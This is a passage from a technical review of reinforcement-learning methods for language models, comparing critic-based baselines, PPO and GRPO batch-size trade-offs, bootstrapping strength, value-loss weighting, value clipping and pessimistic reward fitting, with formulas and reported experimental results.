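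A program can estimate the best weight without knowing the true values by checking which mixture best predicts the observed returns. The TETHER baseline of Venkatraman and colleagues does this. For response $i$, with $G_i$ for its return, it mixes the leave-one-out mean $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ with the critic's prediction and fits the weight $w$ by least squares:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-w)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + w\,\hat V(s_{i,t}), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{i,t}\big(G_i - b_{i,t}\big)^2.$$

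The program avoids the bias of EVPO's switch by fitting $\hat w$ only after it has calculated the current batch's advantages, then applying the result to the next batch. TETHER's weight starts at 0 and moves 5% of the way towards each new estimate, so even if the best weight were 1 from the beginning, it would take 14 steps to reach 0.5 and 45 to reach 0.9.

Because the fit minimises squared error, it also penalises a constant offset in the critic's predictions. The critic that predicts 1.4 and 0.6 would get a weight of only 0.05 in groups of eight, although its explained variance is the highest possible. Mixing in a critic helps less when the group mean is more accurate. Adding the noisy critic lowers the mean squared advantage from 0.18 to 0.15 with two responses per prompt, but only from 0.103 to 0.102 with eight.

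*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies the same idea without a critic by combining each prompt's mean reward with the overall batch mean. It shows that neither mean alone is the best baseline when rewards vary both within and between prompts. In the running example with two responses per prompt, putting 36% of the weight on the overall mean also gives about 0.15. This would work less well with reward-model scores, because the overall mean brings back the arbitrary differences in score level between prompts that each prompt's own mean cancels.

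Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on four tasks with verifiable rewards, using two or three seeds per method. It achieved a higher reward than the ordinary critic on all four. It did better than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, roughly matched it on predicting program inputs and outputs, and did worse on Sudoku. The fitted weight usually stayed between 0 and 1 and close to neither, so both baselines contributed.

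The Sudoku result suggests that prediction error alone is not enough to judge a baseline. The fitted weight on the critic was highest on Sudoku, meaning the critic added the most to the group mean's predictions there, yet the policy learned better with the group mean alone. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that relying only on a poor critic early in training did lasting damage to the run with the ordinary critic. That would not fully explain why TETHER, which starts from the group mean, also did worse than the group mean alone.

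Nobody has yet compared TETHER and EVPO in the same experiment. Venkatraman and colleagues expect the switch to work better when one baseline is clearly better, when batches are too small to estimate a weight, or when the critic changes too fast for a smoothed weight to follow. For reward-model scores, TETHER looks safer because its fit penalises errors in score level. But it uses one weight for every prompt, so if $w$ is 0.5 and the critic misjudges an unfamiliar prompt's level by 1, every advantage on that prompt shifts by 0.5.

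### Weighting a critic by its agreement with the tests

Another way to limit a bad critic's influence is to check its ranking of the responses. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a model to write programs together with a critic that reads each finished program, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether it will pass the tests. The critic's score can't serve as a baseline because it depends on the whole response. ExecuCritic adds it to the advantage instead:

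$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,q\,S_i.$$

$A_i$ is the GRPO advantage from the test results, $S_i$ is the critic's score after the same normalisation, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $q$ is the rank correlation between scores and test results within the group. Using the critic's score in the advantage changes what the policy learns to maximise. Suppose two programs pass and two fail, and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. GRPO would give both passing programs an advantage of +1, but ExecuCritic gives them +1.61 and +1.15, although their test results are the same. Every token in a program still gets the same advantage, so the critic's score doesn't identify the faulty line.

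On six programming benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model solved an average of 48.3% of problems with ExecuCritic and 44.9% with GRPO. Fixing $q$ at 1, which always gives the critic's term full weight, lowered ExecuCritic's score to 46.0%, and removing the term lowered it to 45.2%. Most of the term's benefit therefore depended on weighting it by agreement. Some of the gain over GRPO came from using the critic after training to rank programs and guide further attempts, since allowing only one round of attempts lowered the score to 46.9%.

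The weighting is a weak filter in small groups. For a critic that guesses at random, the rank correlation among eight responses has a standard deviation of 0.38, so the critic's term rarely disappears. A negative correlation reverses the critic's ranking to agree with the test results instead of removing the term. When all eight programs pass or all fail, the correlation is undefined because the test results don't rank them.

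ExecuCritic's safeguard requires checking the critic against a trustworthy outcome. In preference training, the program would have to compare the critic with the reward model's scores or a judge's verdicts. If the critic and the reward model or judge both overrated long answers, their agreement would increase the critic's weight and strengthen the bias.

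## How far should the policy rely on the critic, and when is it worth the cost?

How far the policy should rely on the critic depends mainly on how many rollouts go into each update. When there are few, the critic's predictions remove noise that would otherwise dominate the update. Averaging over many rollouts removes most of that noise without a critic, but the bias from bootstrapping remains if a critic is used. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, by giving PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varying the batch size. Their language-model rewards all came from automatic checks. Two other projects make a case for relying more on the critic, and one of them used a judge's scores as the reward.

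### Alignment and noise scale

Optimisers such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, largely ignore the overall length of a gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare methods by direction alone. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the expected reward and $\hat g$ a method's estimate from one rollout. Two numbers then describe the method:

$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad v = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}.$$

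The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The noise scale $v$ is the variance of a single-rollout estimate divided by the squared length of its average. Using a critic only as a baseline gives $c = 1$. GRPO without division by the standard deviation also has $c = 1$, because its average gradient is shorter than the true one but points in the same direction. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$, and dividing by each group's standard deviation can lower it too.

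Averaging $B$ rollouts leaves the mean estimate $\mu$ unchanged and divides the variance by $B$, so the squared length of the batch gradient averages $\|\mu\|^2(1+v/B)$. Its component along $g$ averages $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing the component by the typical length gives the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+v/B}}.$$

The approximation treats the length of the batch gradient as nearly constant from batch to batch, which is less accurate for small batches. When $B$ is much smaller than $v$, the cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/v}$, so doubling it takes four times as many rollouts. When $B$ is much larger than $v$, the cosine approaches its upper limit, $c$. More rollouts average away the randomness but not the bias. If a method's average update points 45 degrees away from the true gradient, the gradient from a batch of a million rollouts will still point about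 45 degrees away.

### The batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO

Suppose PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale. GRPO's batch gradient then points closer to $g$ when

$$\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2}{1+v_{\text{GRPO}}/B} > \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2}{1+v_{\text{PPO}}/B}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,(B+v_{\text{PPO}}) > c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,(B+v_{\text{GRPO}}).$$

Solving for $B$ gives the crossover batch size:

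$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.7$ and $v = 200$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $v = 2{,}000$. The crossover is (0.49 × 2,000 − 0.9025 × 200) / (0.9025 − 0.49), or about 1,940 rollouts.

| Rollouts per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
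| 256 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 1,940 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Lighter bootstrapping moves the crossover to larger batches. If it raised PPO's alignment to 0.9 and its noise scale to 800, GRPO would need about 9,700 rollouts to overtake PPO. But PPO's updates in small batches would be worse, with the cosine at 64 rollouts falling from 0.34 to 0.24.

If PPO and GRPO are equally aligned, the less noisy method is better at every batch size, though its lead shrinks as the batch grows. If PPO is both less aligned and noisier, GRPO is better at every batch size. This can happen in practice. In the mathematics experiments of Huang, Sheng and Zheng, the ratio of noise to squared signal was higher for PPO than for GRPO. A critic lowers the noise scale only if it predicts returns well enough.

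Longer tasks should also favour a critic. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the squared length of each token's log-probability gradient averages at most $C$, then for a response of $H$ tokens

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \le CH, \qquad v \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

The first bound grows only in proportion to $H$ because gradients at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add. The result covers REINFORCE without a baseline. It allows the noise scale to grow with length but doesn't prove that it will, and it doesn't give an exact crossover between PPO and GRPO.

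### How much of the observed return to keep

Wei and colleagues varied the reliance on the critic with VAPO's length-adaptive setting, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, for a response of $H$ tokens. In the advantage at token $t$, the complete observed return has weight $\lambda^{H-t}$, and the critic's predictions at later tokens have the remaining weight. The return's weight is smallest at the first token, at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in a long response.

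| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ for a 4,000-token response | Weight of the return at the first token | Weight halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9975 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.9995 | 14% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.9998 | 51% | 72% |

The formula works only when $\alpha H$ is above 1. For episodes of five actions with $\alpha = 0.1$, it would give a negative $\lambda$, so Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0. In all their runs, the critic learned from observed returns.

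### Results in control tasks, mathematics and terminal work

The control tasks were Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (a simulated runner). Small networks learned them in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions, with all the reward given at the end and five random seeds per configuration. In the second setting, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on 10,000 math problems, with three seeds. In the third, a 4-billion-parameter agent worked in a Linux terminal for up to 64 turns per task, with one seed. Its reward came from hidden tests on the system's final state.

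PPO scored higher than GRPO at the smallest batch size in every control setting except the shortest version of Pendulum. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons, where a lead means a difference of more than two standard errors. On Pendulum, GRPO needed larger batches to gain a lasting lead over PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ as episodes got longer. It needed 4 rollouts per update for 5-action episodes, 256 for 25-action episodes and 65,536 for 200-action episodes. On the longest HalfCheetah episodes, both lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO were still ahead at 65,536 rollouts per update.

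The language models showed a similar pattern. The table gives average test scores, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal-work benchmarks.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
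| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

When the number of rollouts on mathematics rose from 256 to 1,024, GRPO gained 1.8 points and heavily bootstrapped PPO gained only 0.3, which is consistent with bias limiting PPO. The lightly bootstrapped versions kept pace with GRPO. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, also found that GRPO benefits from extra sampling, with larger groups making its training steadier and more accurate on an arithmetic game with checked answers.

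The differences on mathematics were modest, at most 2.7 points in PPO's favour. The differences on terminal tasks were larger, up to 5.9 points, but less certain. Their standard errors come from evaluating the same trained agents eight times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

The evidence is mixed on whether light bootstrapping improves on a baseline alone. It may add little, since PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size in the control tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Yuan and colleagues got much better results on competition mathematics with $\lambda = 0.99$ than with $\lambda = 1$.

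Wei and colleagues also gave their critics advantages that many developers would not have. They pretrained the language-model critics and provided them with reference solutions for mathematics or the grading tests for terminal tasks. The extra information mattered little on mathematics, the only domain where they checked its effect. It raised the explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but policies trained using critics with and without it had test averages within 0.3 points of each other.

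The cosine formula was tested only in control tasks, where about two million episodes gave an accurate reference for $g$. Its median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. From the shortest episodes to the longest, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. Every version of PPO was less aligned than GRPO on HalfCheetah, and heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic did not always reduce noise even in these tasks. In language-model training, slightly outdated rollouts and AdamW's adjustments weaken the link between this cosine and progress. The language-model scores are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it.

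### GPU-hours at small and large batches

The critic saved the most computing time when it let PPO use a smaller batch. On terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar 32.9%. Generating text accounts for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in these runs, so generating fewer rollouts saved far more GPU time than training the critic used.

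The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal runs with PPO shared. A developer training a single policy would have to add all of that time, but the total of about 141 GPU-hours would still be well under half of GRPO's. The estimate also omits the processor time for the simulated computers in which the agents worked, and including it would increase the smaller batch's advantage.

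At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute, because it had no critic to train. On mathematics, GRPO got its best average at 1,024 rollouts per update, using less compute than any run with a larger batch. So the critic was worth its extra compute only when the compute budget was small.

However, every run in a setting had the same number of updates, so small-batch runs generated far fewer rollouts in total. The results don't show whether GRPO could have made better use of 342 GPU-hours with more updates and smaller batches. Wei and colleagues also used only one starting model per setting and did not vary the critic's size. Smaller critics like those of Liu and colleagues might reduce GRPO's saving at large batches.

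### What would change with preference rewards

The cosine formula holds for any reward, but with a reward model it measures alignment with the gradient of the model's scores, including their errors. The crossover probably comes at smaller batches in preference training, for two reasons. Chat replies are much shorter than terminal sessions, so GRPO's noise scale should be lower. A reward model's arbitrary score levels also add noise to PPO's updates, but not to GRPO's, until the critic has learned them. If a person or a large judge model has to grade every rollout, however, each rollout costs more and the critic's savings grow.

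The most direct evidence on relying on the critic with a reward model comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that more bootstrapping led to a lower reward. Their lightest bootstrapping, at $\lambda = 0.95$, relies on the critic less than a comparison with the values above suggests, because their replies were short. In a 60-token reply, about 5% of the observed score reaches the first token, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.33. In a 17-token reply, 44% reaches it, which is close to the light bootstrapping that did no visible harm on mathematics.

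This suggests that preference training tolerates less bootstrapping, but the two groups also trained their critics differently, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't vary the batch size. Until someone repeats the batch-size comparison with a reward model, $\lambda = 1$ is the safer default for preference rewards, and a critic is most useful where rollouts or scores are scarce.

### Replacing the outcome with the critic's prediction

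A developer could also vary how much the policy relies on the critic from problem to problem. Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), the method in *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), uses $\lambda = 0$ on problems where the critic has proved accurate and $\lambda = 1$ on the rest.

AC2 keeps a store of past rollouts. At each step, the program cuts some of them off at a random point and samples 16 continuations from each cut. On problems where the critic isn't yet accurate, the continuations run to the end and receive real scores. On the others, each continuation stops after at most 10,000 tokens, and the critic predicts the final score from there. With $v_i$ for the real score or the prediction, the advantage of continuation $i$ is

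$$\hat A_i = v_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j.$$

In a smaller invented example, if the critic predicts 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for four unfinished continuations, their advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The policy can learn from these advantages before any continuation reaches an answer. A full response can take 50,000 tokens, so stopping early avoids generating many tokens.

A problem qualifies for early stopping if the critic's average error over the last five steps is below 0.20, its last recorded error on that problem is below 0.18, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. The program still runs a quarter of the qualifying problems to the end to check the critic. The critic is the policy model itself, which answers a short question about the expected score with a number between 0 and 1. Where possible, its prompt includes a successful earlier solution.

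Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for olympiad problems. A judge model graded each proof from 0 to 7 without a reference solution or problem-specific rubric. Such a grade is closer to a preference reward than a check of the final answer would be, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on taste. AC2 matched GRPO's best test score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later peaked at 20.6%. That comparison excludes the computation for the critic, the judge and the gradient steps. When scored on the best of 16 attempts instead of the average, both methods levelled off at about the same score.

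The ablations changed when the policy relied on the critic, but none swept $\lambda$ alone. The clearest evidence against relying on the critic for every problem comes from removing the check on individual problems. In a version without groups or full-length checks, the score at step 40 was 13.1% when the program used the critic on every problem and 15.3% when it used the critic only where it had proved accurate, which was 18% of the sampled problems at that step. The two runs had different starting points, so the comparison isn't exact. Dropping only the full-length checks did less damage, with a peak score of 18.7%.

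The critic was also less useful over shorter stretches of text. With 2,000-token continuations, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%, although this run also used more closely spaced cuts. A longer continuation can change the chance of success more, so real differences between continuations are easier to distinguish from the critic's errors. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 for 10,000-token chunks therefore requires much less trust in the critic than setting it to 0 for single tokens.

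The accuracy check measures whether the critic gets a problem's average score roughly right, but the policy learns from differences between continuations. A critic that predicted 0.1 for every continuation of a problem with an average score of 0.1 would pass this check but provide no learning signal. At step 80, advantages from the critic correlated at 0.39 with advantages from final scores. Even a perfect critic's correlation would be below 1, because what happens after the prediction also affects the final score.

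AC2 must revisit the same problems to learn where its critic is accurate, which Wen and colleagues call its largest limitation. This would be a serious obstacle in preference training that uses each prompt only once or twice. A rubric grade could replace AC2's requirement of a correct solution, but a raw reward-model score has no obvious threshold for success.

### Building the critic around changes in value

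The policy can rely heavily on a critic only if the critic can predict whether the latest text has made success more or less likely. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter policy and estimated the true value at nine points in each, using up to 128 new continuations per point. An ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction of change between neighbouring points correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% later, about what chance would give. At $\lambda = 0$, where the predicted change is itself the advantage, such a critic gives the policy little useful guidance.

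Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) uses a fact about probabilities to build a better critic. If the final reward $R$ is 0 or 1, the value $V(s_t)$ is the probability of success given the text so far. Each new token is evidence about the outcome, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, and the next token is twice as common in responses that succeed as in those that fail. The odds double from 1 to 2, so the chance of success rises to 0.67. A second such token would double the odds again and raise the chance to 0.8.

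An ordinary critic predicts every value separately. TPPO's critic outputs a number $f(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

The method trains these probabilities on the final outcome with cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Each increment affects every later prediction, so the losses on all those predictions help train it. The method needs no extra rollouts or labels for intermediate steps, but the learned increments are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

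With eight responses per prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics tests with TPPO, 37.5% with PPO and 38.5% with GRPO. With one response per prompt, TPPO scored 44.9% and PPO 37.4%. Training the ordinary critic with the cross-entropy loss improved its results, but TPPO still scored higher, so the running sum seems to help too.

Wang and colleagues then set the policy's $\lambda$ to 1, 0.95 and 0 while the critic kept learning from observed returns. TPPO beat PPO at every setting. For $\lambda = 0$, they calculated one advantage per segment of text and gave it to every token in the segment, so this experiment also didn't rely on changes at single tokens. The results show that a better critic helps at several levels of reliance, but not that more reliance is better. All the main TPPO experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

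The improved critic still predicts the direction of change poorly. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, TPPO's was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. Restricting the test to changes larger than one standard error raised the figures only to 53.9% and 51.1%. These results are weak support for setting $\lambda = 0$, even though TPPO's predictions were clearly more useful as a baseline.

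The experiments used checked rewards of 0 or 1. The same derivation applies to a judge's binary verdict, but not directly to a reward-model score. A developer could convert the score into the probability of beating a fixed reference answer and train the critic on that probability. The identity would then hold for the outcome of this hypothetical comparison, but the critic's predictions would match the policy's reward only if the policy were trained to maximise the same win probability.

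## At what strength does a value constraint stop the policy from learning?

No published experiment gives a general threshold, because the threshold depends on how the value function affects the policy. If the two share a network, a heavily weighted value loss can account for most of each gradient step. Under simple assumptions this case has a definite threshold, but the Adam optimiser changes it. If the networks are separate, the value function acts through the advantages or a penalty, and it can hinder learning by lagging behind the policy or by underrating uncertain responses. In the most complete sweep of pessimistic value estimates, a medium setting worked best and no setting stopped learning. No published study appears to have varied the value-loss weight under preference-style rewards and reported both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

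### The value-loss weight in a shared network

When the policy and critic share parameters, Schulman and colleagues combine their losses into one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + c_v\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} - c_e\,\mathcal{H},$$

where $c_v$ is the value-loss weight and the last term is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise adds a weighted value loss to the policy loss at every token.

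A large $c_v$ slows the policy mainly through gradient clipping. Let $C$ be the longest gradient that clipping allows, and $g_p$ and $g_v$ the lengths of the policy and value gradients. If the two are orthogonal, the fraction of the policy's step that survives clipping is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\sqrt{g_p^2 + c_v^2\,g_v^2}}\right).$$

Suppose the policy gradient has length 0.1, the value gradient has length 10, and the limit is 1.

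| Value-loss weight | Length before clipping | Policy step that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% |

The policy starts to slow at a weight just under 0.1, where the combined gradient reaches the limit. Above that, its step shrinks in inverse proportion to the weight. A weight of 1 therefore slows the policy tenfold but doesn't stop it, so 1,000 updates would take it only about as far as 100 otherwise would.

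These lengths are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Shen and colleagues saw much larger gradients in critic training than in policy training, with checked rewards and separate networks. The imbalance also changes during training. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic's value loss fell from 19 to about 0.05 during pretraining, and the length of its gradient fell by three orders of magnitude. If the value gradient in the example shrank from 10 to 0.01, the policy would still take its full step even with a weight of 1. A heavy weight probably harms the policy most early in training, so training the critic before the first policy update should help. In a shared network, this warm-up has to be limited to the value head, because otherwise it changes the policy too.

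Reward-model scores make the threshold harder to predict. If a critic's predictions start near 0 and the scores are around 5, its first errors are much larger than they could be with a reward of 0 or 1, and the value gradient grows with the error. A weight that worked for mathematics may therefore be too large for a reward model unless the developer rescales the scores.

The value and policy gradients may also oppose each other. With a weight of 1, a cosine of only −0.01 between them cancels the policy's progress, because the value gradient's length of 10 times 0.01 equals the policy gradient's length of 0.1. With a weight of 0.1, the cosine must be −0.1. Changing the clipping limit would not help in either case, because the combined gradient has no component in the policy gradient's direction.

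### How Adam changes the arithmetic

Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant therefore has almost no effect on the update, even if clipping shrinks every gradient to a tenth of its size.

But Adam cannot separate the two losses where they act on the same parameter. A large value gradient increases the divisor, which shrinks the policy's part of the update. The table compares the policy's part of the update with its size under the policy loss alone, using the same gradient lengths as before.

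| Optimiser and parameters | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with joint clipping | 99.5% | 10% |
| Adam, with each loss acting on different parameters | about 100% | about 100% |
| Adam, with both losses spread evenly over the same parameters | 10% | 1% |

So a weight of 0.1, which is harmless under plain gradient descent, could shrink the policy's step by 90% under Adam. A real shared network lies between the last two rows, because the policy's output layer receives no value gradient but the layers below it receive gradients from both losses. These figures are calculations for idealised gradients, not measurements.

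With a decay rate of 0.999, Adam also averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates, so a burst of large value gradients at the start of training can keep the policy's steps small long after the critic has settled.

### Shared and separate networks with preference rewards

Two projects compared shared and separate parameters for the policy and critic under learned reward models. In the ablation from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, separate networks reached clearly higher reward than a shared one. A separate critic can also start from the reward model, so part of the gain may come from better initial predictions.

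*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that froze a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The policy and critic shared an adapter in one version and had separate adapters in the other. GPT-4 compared the outputs of five training methods, and the table gives each version's expected win rate against the other methods, in percent.

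| Version | GPT-4-LLM | Open-source assistant data | Reddit summaries | StackExchange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 48.5 | 49.7 | 42.6 | 53.2 | 48.5 |
| One shared adapter | 50.4 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Two adapters | 54.1 | 51.0 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The average rose by 7 points with two adapters and fell by 2 with one shared adapter. On a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested on two of the datasets, the average rose from 43.5 to 52.3 with two adapters and to 47.5 with one, so sharing reduced the gain by about half.

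The policy with the shared adapter still changed during training, however. On the summaries, it went from covering 13.3% of the reference text's words to 16.9%, compared with 19.2% for the two-adapter version. Its win rate barely changed, so it was learning something, but little that helped it win the judge's comparisons. On StackExchange, it learned to repeat its answers. PPO with entirely separate models had the same problem there, so sharing can't be the only cause.

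Santacroce and colleagues suspect that sharing made PPO's usual instability worse. A single adapter also has fewer trainable parameters than two, which could account for some of the difference. The comparison shows that sharing can eliminate half or more of the gain from preference training, but it doesn't identify a harmful value-loss weight, because the versions did not differ in that weight. Sharing reduced memory use only slightly, from 71.1 GB to 67.9 GB.

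Separate networks avoid most of these problems because the value gradient never reaches the policy's parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the critic starts as a copy of the policy with a value head in place of the output layer. With separate networks, $c_v$ only rescales the critic's gradient, and Adam largely cancels that rescaling, so the critic's learning rate matters more than $c_v$. Clipping both networks' gradients together can still shrink the policy's gradient, but Adam corrects for that if the shrinkage is steady.

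### Limits on how far the critic can move

Some PPO implementations also clip the critic's updates. With $V_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction before the current batch of updates and $\hat R$ for the target, they use

$$V^{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}},\,-\epsilon_v,\,\epsilon_v), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big((V-\hat R)^2,\ (V^{\text{clip}}-\hat R)^2\big)\big].$$

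Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 3 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. Once the prediction $V$ rises past 0.2, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped error and no longer depends on $V$, so the gradient is zero and the prediction stops improving. If the prediction instead falls to −0.25, the unclipped error is larger, and the full gradient pulls the prediction back. A prediction can therefore approach its target by only about 0.2 per batch, and needs at least about 15 batches to get from 0 to 3. The limit is approximate because updates for other responses can also move the prediction.

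*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that many implementations omit value clipping, and that the clipping limit $\epsilon_v$ is measured in units of value, unlike PPO's limit on probability ratios. A limit of 0.2 is therefore a fifth of the range when the reward is 0 or 1, but a smaller fraction for reward-model scores, which may span several points. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* took about 20 steps to raise its average prediction from −5.5 to the average return. At 0.2 per batch, it would have needed 28 batches just to reach 0.

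The critic falls further behind with each batch if returns rise faster than the value constraint lets its predictions rise. If the average return grows by 0.3 per batch and predictions by 0.2, the gap widens by 0.1 per batch. The outdated critic then adds noise to the policy's updates and, if $\lambda$ is below 1, also biases them. With only one gradient step per batch, value clipping has no effect, because the prediction still equals $V_{\text{old}}$ at the start of that step.

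Few experiments measure how strong a value constraint must be to stop learning. Shen and colleagues clip the value loss in S3AC and still get strong results with verifiable rewards, so a policy can learn with value clipping, but they do not isolate its effect. For preference rewards, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides indirect evidence that an inaccurate critic hurts training. Its method alternates PPO with retraining the reward model. More PPO updates between retrainings gave a higher final reward and a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The researchers suspect that the critic was inaccurate early in training, but did not establish this as the cause. Each new reward model can also change the score levels the critic must predict, and a tight value clip would slow the critic's adjustment to them.

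A critic can also change too little within a response. When every token has the same final score $R$ as its target, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) shows that the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is their average. The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. Over many responses, the loss is still lowest when each prediction equals the expected return, so a well-trained critic need not be flat. But on a single sampled response, the loss always favours a flat line.

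A flat critic, which predicts the same value at every token, can stall learning if $\lambda$ is below 1. The only signal is the difference between the reward at the end and the critic's prediction, and GAE shrinks this signal exponentially with distance from the end. In a long response, the policy then learns almost only from the last tokens. This also applies to preference rewards that arrive only at the end.

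### A pessimistic penalty on the best possible value

A policy trained on limited preference data can exploit responses that the reward model overrates. Pessimistic methods guard against this by assuming lower values where the data leave room for doubt. Goshvadi, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build this assumption into the fitting of the reward:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\big\{\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) + \alpha\,J^*(r)\big\}.$$

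Here $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the comparisons $\mathcal{D}$, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest value of expected reward minus the KL penalty that any policy could achieve under $r$. A larger $\alpha$ favours reward functions under which even the best policy does poorly. The method uses this form for a fixed dataset. When it collects new comparisons during training, it reverses the sign of the second term to encourage exploration.

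The arbitrary score level of each prompt would make the penalty meaningless, because subtracting a constant from every score lowers $J^*$ without affecting the fit. Goshvadi and colleagues therefore require the average score to be zero under a fixed distribution of responses, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. They then rewrite the problem in terms of the policy, as DPO does. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

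$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

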